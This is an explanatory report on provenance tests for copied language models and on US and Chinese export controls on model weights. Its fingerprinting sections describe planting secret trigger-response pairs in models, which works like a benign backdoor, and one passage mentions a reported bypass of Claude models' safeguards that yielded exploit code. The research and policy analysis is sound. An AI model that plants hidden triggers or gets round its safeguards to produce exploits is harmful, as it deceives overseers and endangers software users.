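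## Tracing a copied model: comparing weights, planted fingerprints and tests of outputs

An internal name and a tokenizer linked Cursor's Composer 2 to Kimi. Since 2025 researchers have published tests that give much stronger evidence of a model's origin. These tests differ mainly in what the investigator needs to see.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|
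| Weight comparison | Both sets of weights | The two models share an origin |
| Planted fingerprint | Answers from the suspect, and secrets planted before release | The suspect descends from the marked model |
| Output test | Answers from the suspect, a candidate parent and unrelated models | The suspect behaves more like the candidate than unrelated models do |

### Comparing two sets of weights

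Before training a model, the developer sets its weights to random numbers. Training changes the weights but leaves traces of their starting values, which a fine-tuned model inherits from its parent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these traces to test whether two models share an origin.

The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test is meant to reject, is that the two models started from separate random numbers. Models that did so count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

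The test relies on the order of a model's units. A unit is a small calculating element with its own row of weights, and each layer of a model has thousands of them. Their order has no effect on what the model does, so two independently trained models have no reason to hold similar units in the same positions. A fine-tuned copy usually does, because fine-tuning adjusts each unit where it is. For each layer, the investigator takes three steps:

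1. Compare every unit in one model with every unit in the other, using a standard measure of how similar two rows of numbers are.
2. Pair the units off, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairs keep to the original order.

The measure in the third step, the test statistic, is Spearman's rank correlation. If a layer has h units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner, then:

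r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Suppose a layer had only five units. If each unit's partner has the same position in the other model, every d is zero and r is 1. If the partners come in the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and r is −0.3.

The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. Five units would be in perfect order by chance once in 120 times. One layer of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, so a high correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance. The investigator then combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

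A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if two models are unrelated, not the probability that they are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture, giving 210 pairs, 141 of them unrelated. About seven of those 141 should have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The test detected all 69 related pairs and would have done so at a much stricter threshold, because their p-values were negligible. Many were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

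It also linked Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2-70B. But it can't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third, so an investigator needs other evidence, such as release dates, to establish who copied whom.

The exact p-value depends only on how the developer trained its own model, so the developer doesn't have to trust the suspect's owner. But both models must have the same architecture, and someone can disguise a copy by rearranging its weights without changing how it behaves. A second test covers both cases. It pairs the units of one model with those of the other at two points inside each layer, then checks whether the two pairings agree. This test still detected a copy after the researchers had retrained single layers from scratch.

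The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different starting points and applied four tests at four stages of training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

Anyone can compare two published models in this way. When a company keeps its model on its own servers, an outsider needs the company's cooperation or a court order to make the comparison.

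### Secret prompts planted before release

Before release, a developer can prepare for that problem by fine-tuning its model on secret pairs of prompts and responses. It can later send the prompts to a suspect model and count how many of the secret responses come back.

The responses have to be odd enough that other models rarely give them, but natural enough that learning them doesn't damage the model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues pick them from just outside the most likely continuations in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025). One of their prompts ends with "they play a vital role". Most models would probably continue with "in", but the marked model continues with "as enzymes". Since the prompts look like ordinary text, a company hosting a copy can't easily filter them out.

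More precisely, the developer ranks the possible next tokens (the pieces of text a model works with) by probability. It skips those at the top that together account for 80 per cent, then chooses at random among the next k. Because the choice is random and secret, an unmarked model should hit on it at most one time in k. If the developer sends M prompts and makes an accusation when at least m responses match, the chance of a false accusation is at most:

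exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

This holds when m is larger than M/k, the number of matches that luck could produce on average. With k = 3, as in the main experiments, 15 matches on 20 prompts give a limit of about one in a thousand. At the same match rate, 45 matches on 60 prompts give a limit of about one in a billion.

A host that has seen a prompt can block it afterwards, so Nasery and colleagues treat each prompt as usable only once. They planted 24,576 pairs in Llama 3.1-8B with little loss on a standard benchmark, whereas an earlier scheme with natural-looking prompts began to damage the model after a few hundred. At 60 prompts a check, the pairs allow about 400 checks, or fewer if later training has erased some of them.

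Many companies that host models add standing instructions to everything a user types, which can also interfere with detection. In one experiment, this cut the detection rate from 99 to 55 per cent. Including such instructions when planting the pairs brought it back to 98 per cent.

A dishonest developer might invent its "secret" prompts after seeing a rival model's answers. Developers can prevent this by using a cryptographic method to derive the responses from a secret key, which makes a false claim practically impossible to construct. A developer has to plant the fingerprint before release, so this method can't trace the many unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

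### Testing whether two models give the same answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires neither the suspect model's weights nor any advance preparation. It works because a fine-tuned model still often picks the same next token as its parent.

Testers send the original model and the suspected copy short, unfinished sentences with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The share of prompts on which the models agree means little by itself, because separately trained models also agree quite often. In one set of small models, pairs agreed on an average of 33 per cent of prompts, and the most similar pair agreed on 64 per cent.

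The investigator therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models known not to be its parents. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the candidate parent no more often than with that control. The investigator makes an accusation only after rejecting every one of these hypotheses.

The researchers tried the test on 100 fine-tuned versions of ten popular models, and on a second set of 531 smaller models, of which 383 had a known parent. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants.

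Those rates depend on good controls. When the researchers used only four controls, chosen at random, 55 per cent of accusations were correct in the first collection and fewer than 10 per cent in the second. The rates also depend on how many of the suspected models were derived from another model. About 72 per cent of the models in the second collection had a known parent, so an investigator should expect a larger share of false accusations when checking a group in which most models have no such parent.

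### A worked example

Suppose a developer suspects that a rival's hosted model is a fine-tuned version of its own. (The figures are invented, apart from the average of 33 per cent.)

1. The developer sends 1,000 prompts to the suspect, to its own model and to ten controls.
2. The suspect agrees with the developer's model on 520 prompts, or 52 per cent.
3. It agrees with the controls on 33 per cent of prompts on average, and with the closest control on 45 per cent.
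4. The developer compares 52 per cent with 45 per cent, the hardest comparison to pass. The pooled rate is 48.5 per cent, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.485 × 0.515 × 2/1,000), or about 0.022.
5. The difference of 0.07 is about 3.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.0009.

That is well below 0.05, and the other nine comparisons are easier, so the developer has reasonable evidence against the one model it suspected.

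Suppose an investigator has no particular parent in mind and checks the same suspect against 100 published models, none of which is the real parent. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false match, the investigator should expect about five false matches. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one would be over 99 per cent.

The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates, the threshold becomes 0.0005, and the p-value of 0.0009 no longer passes. Evidence that would be convincing if the suspected parent had been named in advance can therefore be unconvincing if it was picked from 100 candidates. Sending 2,000 prompts would solve this, because the same rates of agreement would give a p-value of about 0.000005.

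Nikolić and colleagues' version for many candidates first finds the most similar model, then tests it against all the others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes a method that produces a list of possible parents, which should include the true ones at a chosen level of confidence. A list is less specific than a single name, but it avoids overstating certainty when several candidates are closely related.

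More prompts reduce errors due to chance, but not errors caused by real similarities between unrelated models. In the experiments, the test found more of the true descendants when it used more prompts, but a larger share of its accusations were wrong because it also began to pick up resemblances that didn't come from descent.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two Pythia models, trained separately on nearly the same text, agreed on 80 per cent of prompts. One of them agreed with a fine-tuned version of itself on only 77 per cent. The agreement test would have classed the two separate models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. That p-value rules out chance as the cause of the agreement, but not similar training data, and many companies train on much the same parts of the internet.

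### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this error with a test based on the order of a model's training data. Developers normally shuffle this data, so no independent developer could reproduce the order by accident. A finished model gives slightly higher probability to text used late in training than to text used early, and models derived from it keep some of this pattern.

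The developer takes a sample of its training text, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage, and correlates these probabilities with the order in which its own model was trained on the passages. If the suspect is independent, there should be no correlation, even if its owner used exactly the same data. The null hypothesis is therefore that the suspect is independent of the developer's training run, and the p-value is exact.

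The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with published training data. The p-value was around 0.00000001 or lower in all but six cases. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, which partly explains why the test missed them.

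The test did not link the two Pythia models that the agreement test had wrongly linked. It also showed that the published files for one Pythia model matched the training order of a different version, apparently because they were mislabelled.

A typical test would have cost about $180 at the prices of a small OpenAI model in May 2025, so cost isn't a serious obstacle. The test works best when the host reveals the probabilities behind each answer, but one experiment produced a p-value of 0.00016 from the answers alone.

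The larger obstacle is that the developer must have kept a record of its training order and be willing to show some of it to a court or an auditor. Many developers keep their training data secret for commercial or copyright reasons. The researchers suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

They also tried to identify a model from published text, without querying the suspect model. One version needed several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a typical social media account would provide. Another sometimes worked with a few hundred tokens, but the developer had to repeat the last part of the original model's training several times on reshuffled data. This version also stopped working once someone had fine-tuned the copy on even a modest amount of new text.

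### What survives later changes

Fine-tuning is the most common change, and the one that weight comparison handles best. The test in the 2025 study still linked Llemma, a mathematical model, to Llama 2 after further training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's original training. Some other measures have done less well in newer work. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older ways of comparing weights gave clearly lower similarity for some fine-tuned models. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that existing approaches can fail to tell models apart in many cases of disputed lineage.

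A model loses its planted prompts gradually. After fine-tuning on a common instruction data set, Llama 3.1-8B kept 77 per cent of 1,024 planted pairs, and over 60 per cent when the developer had planted 8,192. At 77 per cent, a check with 60 prompts would produce about 46 matches, enough to meet the one-in-a-billion limit above. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) planted fingerprints by a different method and found that most of the models it tested kept them almost intact.

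Output tests are more easily affected by ordinary changes in how a company runs a model. *Stemma* (2026) notes that the answers these tests compare can shift with the prompt or hosting arrangement as well as with fine-tuning, and reports more consistent results from its own method. Most output tests also cover only text, and *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these tests don't transfer easily to models that also accept images.

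Merging dilutes a planted fingerprint. When Nasery and colleagues blended a marked model equally with another version of Llama, 61 per cent of the planted pairs remained, but only about 10 per cent remained when the marked model made up a fifth of the blend. Weight comparison has an advantage when somebody builds a model from recognisable parts of others, because an investigator can test each part separately. Zhu and colleagues did this to find which components of one hybrid model came from Mistral's 7B model.

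Compression takes two main forms. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, and the marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* survived it. Pruning removes parts of the model, and *CTCC* (2025) found that removing 10 or 20 per cent substantially weakened most earlier planted fingerprints. Pruning is less of a problem for weight comparison. Zhu and colleagues could identify which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1-8B when it made a smaller model.

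Distillation is the hardest case, because the student model need not contain any of its teacher's weights. The weight test treats the two as independent, so a correct result would not identify the student as a copy. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports similarity scores of at least 0.987 after distillation, but it compared the students with the models their makers had started from, rather than with their teachers. For example, the score for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 linked it to Qwen.

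A fingerprint triggered by an ordinary secret prompt is also unlikely to pass to the student, because whoever distils the model would have to send that prompt by chance. A fingerprint that affects many answers is more likely to be passed on. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes one attached to the whole subject of school mathematics. When none of the student's 1,000 training questions were mathematical, none of 100 test prompts revealed the fingerprint. With 50 mathematical questions, 57 of the test prompts revealed it, above the threshold of 22.

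A developer can also give the teacher's text a statistical pattern that the student picks up. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector flagged about 80 per cent of texts from students of a marked model, but only 1.3 to 1.4 per cent from students of an unmarked one. Marking text can make it worse, though. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) reduces this loss of quality by choosing the words most likely to leave a detectable trace in a student. All these marks have to be in the answers before distillation. They could help with Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot and others only if Anthropic had already been marking Claude's answers.

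Most of these experiments involve people who modified a model for ordinary reasons. Nikolić and colleagues deliberately exclude anyone who knows about the test and tries to defeat it. Success rates against such a person would probably be lower, especially for tests that use only outputs.

### Identifying the model or identifying the recipient

If every copy of a model has the same fingerprint, a match identifies the model but not who passed the files on, much as a rifle's pattern identifies only its design. As with the captured Kalashnikov, finding out who did requires a different mark in each copy and a register of who received it.

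Nasery and colleagues show how a developer that shares a model with chosen partners could trace a leaked copy to one of them. The developer prepares a pool of secret prompts and plants a random selection in each partner's copy. With a pool of 2,048 and a 24.3 per cent chance of including each prompt, a copy contains about 498 of them, and any two copies share about 121. If an unmodified copy turns up on a stranger's server, the developer tries all 2,048 prompts and compares the results with each partner's selection. There should be about 498 matches for the partner whose copy it was and about 121 for any other partner.

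The copies deliberately share some prompts, because if every copy had entirely separate prompts, recipients who compared their copies could find the differences and hide them. In tests with 2,048 versions of a model, the random scheme almost always identified at least one recipient when three had pooled their copies. It isn't guaranteed to identify the whole group, and the number of prompts needed rises steeply as the group grows.

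Meta could have used such a scheme for its first LLaMA release, because it approved the researchers who received the weights. If Meta had given each researcher a differently marked copy, it might have learned whose copy had leaked. The researcher who received that copy might still have been innocent, since somebody else could have taken the files from their university's servers.

Everyone who downloads a public model anonymously gets identical files, and there is no register of who received them. The website may record only each downloader's internet address. Marking each download would mean fine-tuning a new version every time, and people may download a model millions of times a month. Many open licences also allow people to pass the files on, so there is often no leaker to find.

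## Export controls on weights: the US rule of 2025, the order of June 2026 and China's draft list

Tracing can show where a copied model came from, but only after the copy has spread. An export control applies earlier, when weights or access to them first cross a border, much as an export licence does for rifle drawings. The United States made a general rule on weights in January 2025 and never enforced it. In June 2026 it issued an order about two models from one company and withdrew it after 18 days. China proposed a list of controlled AI technologies in October 2026.

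### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared in the last week of the Biden administration. It mostly dealt with advanced chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. A company needed a licence to send a model's weights to any country if the weights were unpublished and training had taken more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication).

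Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about three months, if each managed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training. Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items* (2025) reports that the bureau estimated that fewer than five models in the world exceeded the threshold. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that the bureau did not believe any existing model met the terms of the control. On either account, the rule mainly concerned future models.

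Companies based in the United States or 18 close allies could use an exception, but had to meet security conditions for weights they stored elsewhere. The bureau would normally refuse licences for other recipients. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in data centres that used certain American technology, including fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights.

The storage conditions for weights resembled those for missiles in a depot. According to AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), operators had to keep controlled weights in windowless server rooms, on machines that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast data could leave. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to narrow functions such as answering prompts. For a file the size of Kimi K3's weights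 (1.56 terabytes), this restriction would apply to any interface that could send out about 100 kilobytes a second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this strictness by pointing out that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

### Why the rule left out published weights

The storage conditions ended with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could therefore have posted its most advanced weights on a public website without a licence, but it would have needed one to send the same weights to a hospital in Poland, and the bureau would normally have refused to grant one.

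Legally, open weights were outside the rule because the exclusion for published information covered them. To control them, the bureau would have had to narrow that exclusion, as it had done for gun files in 2020. It chose not to, calling this "consistent with its general practice" and citing the NTIA's 2024 report, which had recommended monitoring open weights rather than restricting them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the bureau's judgement in the rule that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being.

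The rule also excluded any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published model, because there is little point in restricting exports of a model when people can download an equivalent. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would immediately have become exempt.

The reasoning makes sense, but the measure is crude. A badly trained open model could have freed a better closed one just because its developer had used more chips. It also seems to have let any developer with enough chips, in any country, loosen the American control by publishing. A company could even retrain a published model in private and export the result, up to a limit that WilmerHale puts at 10 per cent of the training operations and the legal-news site National Law Review at 25 per cent. (Both also describe a fixed minimum, and they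 disagree about that too.)

The essay on LessWrong criticizes the United States for spending three years building controls to slow Chinese AI and then leaving most open-source development outside them. But a rule on American publication would have had limited reach. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that leading American closed models now face cheaper competition from the open models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot.

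On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody found out how it would have worked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. A year later, lawyers still described the rule's status differently. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of not enforcing it.

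In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In June 2026 the same administration used export law against two closed models.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, in any country, use two of its advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

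According to Mayer Brown, press reports traced the order to an American company that had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. A user who bypassed them could reportedly get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic responded that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

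Two weeks later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, sees the reversal as a sign of how hard it is to sustain such a restriction when similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got the safeguards, so the order may have achieved what officials wanted.

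### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China. No earlier letter was known to cover every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is a poor fit for an order that also applied to Canadian office workers. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

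It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets an answer and never sees the weights. Under the regulations, a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But according to Harvard Law Review, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless the technology is actually revealed. Three of the Bureau's published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also treat remote use of cloud software as outside the controls if the provider transfers no technology or source code.

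Mayer Brown infers that the bureau has no power over remote access now, because Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would grant it. The opinions are better evidence than the bill, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims.

The government's most plausible reply is that access slowly leaks technology through distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can, with effort, recover a program's source code from its object code, yet giving a foreigner object code in the United States does not count as an export. This is a good legal argument, though it may understate how practical distillation has become. Anthropic itself had complained in February of large-scale distillation. Even so, the risk of distillation is a better reason to limit accounts that send a suspicious number of queries than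 to ban one person from asking one question.

The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the published-information exclusion by arguing that its models were already widely available. This argument seems weak because people could use the models but couldn't obtain them. It would also be odd for Anthropic to argue both that access reveals nothing and that it amounts to publication.

Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. That theory could support an order about particular outputs, but Lutnick's letter named the models.

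An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court presumably had little reason to decide the question.

The order had an immediate effect because Anthropic could switch the models off. If it had published the weights a month earlier, people with the files could have kept running the models even if Anthropic closed its own service. The export regulations would also have stopped applying to the files, unless the Commerce Department had written an exception like the one for gun files, which mainly restrains known companies.

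### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

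Observers had expected Beijing to stop open releases since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing, and some took this as a final decision in favour of openness. Webster pointed out in August that Xi's next point was about security and control, and that Chinese regulations on generative AI formally give development and security equal emphasis. Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. The draft list appears to be an attempt to pursue both development and security.

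If the exemption covers only what is already public, the developer of a new restricted model would still need a simplified licence before publishing it. Officials would then have to decide just before publication, which cannot be reversed. The 2025 American rule never required a decision at that point. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 left two weeks for one.

The effect of this control would depend on which models the ministry restricts and how quickly it approves their export. The ministry has said that most AI technology will stay freely exportable. If it granted licences automatically within days, the system would be closer to a register of releases. It would prevent very few of them, though officials could still find the record useful.

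| | US rule, 2025 | US order, 2026 | China's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Sending closed weights above 10^26 operations abroad | Any foreign person's access to two named models | Exporting listed technologies, including some models |
| Use through a provider's servers | No new restriction | Restricted | Not covered |
| Weights already published | Excluded | Not at issue, as neither model was published | Exempt |
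| First open release of a new model | No licence needed | Not addressed | Apparently a simplified licence, if the model is on the list |
| Outcome | Never enforced | Withdrawn after 18 days | Proposed in October 2026 |

### What governments could still control after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement one, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

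For large models, hosting is the obvious candidate for control. Some American proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare.

Export law would be poorly suited to this. When an American cloud company runs a downloaded Chinese model for a customer abroad, the old opinions on remote access suggest that it exports nothing. A second obstacle is that the model is already published. The Remote Access Security Act might remove the first obstacle but not necessarily the second. A liability law could avoid both, and so could sanctions, to a limited extent. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop American companies from paying it for the right to host Kimi. They would have less effect on a model under the MIT licence, because a host needs no agreement with the developer. The statute behind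 most US sanctions also protects "informational materials", and a court might decide that weights qualify.

A government could instead forbid companies to sell products built on a listed model. Such products are hard to identify, as the Cursor case showed, so the ban would do little unless officials had the right to inspect a product's weights and compare them with the listed model's. Even then, it would not cover a criminal running a model privately.

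Government purchasing is probably the easiest place to start. An agency can use an ordinary contract to require suppliers to name the model a product is built on, and to refuse products built on certain models. This protects the government's own systems. The wider effect depends on whether suppliers also drop the model for their other customers, and a company with few public contracts has no reason to do so.

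Controls on large computers limit training better than they limit use. The 2025 rule would have let a buyer in most countries outside the closest allies obtain a yearly quota of chips, equal to roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence. At the rate assumed earlier, those chips would need more than four years to train a model at the 10^26 threshold, so the quota was well chosen to limit training. But three H100s have 240 gigabytes of memory, and GLM-5.3, which has already been released, needs at least 217. One year's quota could therefore run roughly 500 copies of it, though the practical number may be lower because this estimate counts only memory. Rented computers were another gap. Sidley noted that the bureau had still not controlled foreign adversaries' access to computing power inside the United States.

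Some researchers want chips that can prove what they are running. In a simple version, the chip calculates a short code from the weights as it loads them, signs the code with a secret key built into the hardware, and sends it to someone who checks it against a list. Changing even one weight changes the code, so a list of banned models would miss almost every fine-tuned or compressed copy. A list of permitted models would catch these copies, but every hospital and university would then need approval for its own fine-tuned version.

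The weight-comparison tests described earlier could recognise many derivatives, but the checker would need the suspect weights or a good summary of them, which businesses may not want to hand over. Most chips already in use would also lack the feature.

None of these measures does much about the small models that people can run at home.

### The July letter and the voluntary review

The industry letter of July 2026 responded to a possible restriction on Chinese open models. Some administration officials had suggested that they were about to impose one in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The letter later had more than 230 signatories, according to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*.

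In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that relying on closed models leaves critical technology with a few providers, whose failures would affect everyone. They say open weights let many more people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

The comparison with software is only partly right. The maintainers of an open-source program can publish a correction for a flaw, and most users will be glad to install it, but people who want a model's help with cyberattacks have no reason to install an update that removes it. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also riskier with released weights because nobody can recall them. But a government that acts on predicted harm will sometimes restrict a model that would have done more good than damage, and it may never discover the mistake.

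Two essays in Just Security make a more practical case against broad restrictions. One argues that export controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the United States and would force developers to check who their users are, which it says would destroy the core of open access. The other predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would send universities, start-ups and other governments to Chinese models. Both arguments are much stronger against a general ban than against a test that stops the occasional dangerous model, since universities could still choose other models under such a test.

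Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took roughly this middle position after critics accused the company of wanting a ban. He denied the accusation, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it stands to gain from limits on open ones, just as Nvidia gains when there are no such limits. A mandatory test would need an agreed standard for passing, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

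The United States has so far relied on a voluntary review. An executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before the letter to Anthropic, set up a way for developers to work with the government before deploying advanced models. Later that month, another developer previewed its new models to officials and, at their request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners.

An article in Tech Policy Press criticises the review for leaving out open weights. It agrees with the industry that a ban would be "a terrible idea", but says that doesn't mean open models should escape requirements to reduce risk. This criticism seems right, and the June order strengthens it. Officials who overlooked a danger in Fable 5 could still act after its release, because Anthropic held the weights. With an open model, only a review before release can lead to a refusal.

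One reason for the omission is that open models have often trailed the best closed ones, so officials may already have seen similar abilities in a closed model. Another is that the review is voluntary, and Chinese developers have little incentive to show an unreleased model to the US government. American agencies can still download a Chinese model the day it is released and test it without permission, which would give hospitals and banks some warning of the attacks it makes easier.

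## Where weights differ from rifles and rifle plans

Export law treats model weights much like rifle drawings, even though the weights are already a finished product and a rifle still has to be made from its drawings.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes closest to a published comparison of weights and small arms, in a short passage that compares weights with the cheap drones used in the war in Ukraine. Drones need production, logistics, operators and maintenance, while people anywhere can copy weights. The table extends that kind of comparison to small arms, using the cases already described.

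| | Rifle | Rifle plans | Gun file | Weights of a large open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a copy | Costs materials and labour, and copies vary | Drawings copy exactly, but machines and training don't | Exact and almost free | Exact and almost free |
| Skill and equipment for a working product | Machine tools and trained workers | A factory, often with the owner's engineers | A printer, materials and some skill | Suitable chips and someone who can set them up |
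| Needed for use | Ammunition | A finished rifle and ammunition | A printed gun and ammunition | Electricity and 8 or more data-centre chips, or a host |
| Changing it | Workshop skills | Redesign and new tooling | Design software | Further training, sometimes for a few hundred dollars |
| Individual identity | Serial number, unless someone erases it | A contract that names the licensee | None | None in a public download |
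| Evidence left by use | Bullets, cartridge cases, sometimes the gun | Rifles with the factory's marks | Bullets and an unmarked gun | Output, plus any records kept by a host or victim |
| Useful life | Half a century or more | Decades | Unlimited for the file | Unlimited for the files, but newer models overtake them in months |
| Lawful users | Armies, police and many civilians | A small number of factories | Hobbyists, where the law allows | Companies, hospitals, researchers and private people |

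### Copying without a factory

Someone who owns a rifle can fire it but needs tools and skill to make another, while someone with only the plans needs a working factory before they can fire anything. An average licensed factory made about 10,000 rifles a year, and India's Kalashnikov plant took almost five years from the contract to source every part in India.

People who download weights get both a working product and the means of making more of it. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes and fit on one 2-terabyte drive. Copying them over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours, and repeated copying doesn't reduce their quality. Hyperstack, a cloud company, had the model serving requests on rented chips 11 minutes after launch.

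Downloading a model's weights gives the user the equivalent of a rifle and its production line, but not the design bureau needed to develop the next generation. Users can improve an open model for some purposes, as Cursor did when it built a better coding model on Kimi, but training a stronger general model still takes computing power that few organisations have. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls an early fear that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone with a leading model could become a leading laboratory. The post argues that people can instead use an open model "but not improve upon it", which is too strong given Cursor's result.

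### What a leading model needs in order to run

In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more final-stage training. The two models are the same size, so tests of K3 are a good guide to the hardware K3.1 Pro needs.

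All the weights normally have to fit in the chips' memory, which rules out ordinary computers. The chipmaker AMD ran one copy of K3 on eight of its MI355X chips. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes using 16 Nvidia H200 chips. Nvidia's set-up guide, *Kimi-K3*, lists 32 H200s or 16 of the newer GB200s, and Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. The figures differ partly because AMD only wanted to get the model running. The larger systems presumably leave room for more users and longer prompts.

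Hyperstack used 32 older H100 chips, which rented for $64 an hour in total. At that rate, five hours would cost $320 and 30 days of continuous use would cost about $46,000. A small company or a reasonably successful criminal group could afford that.
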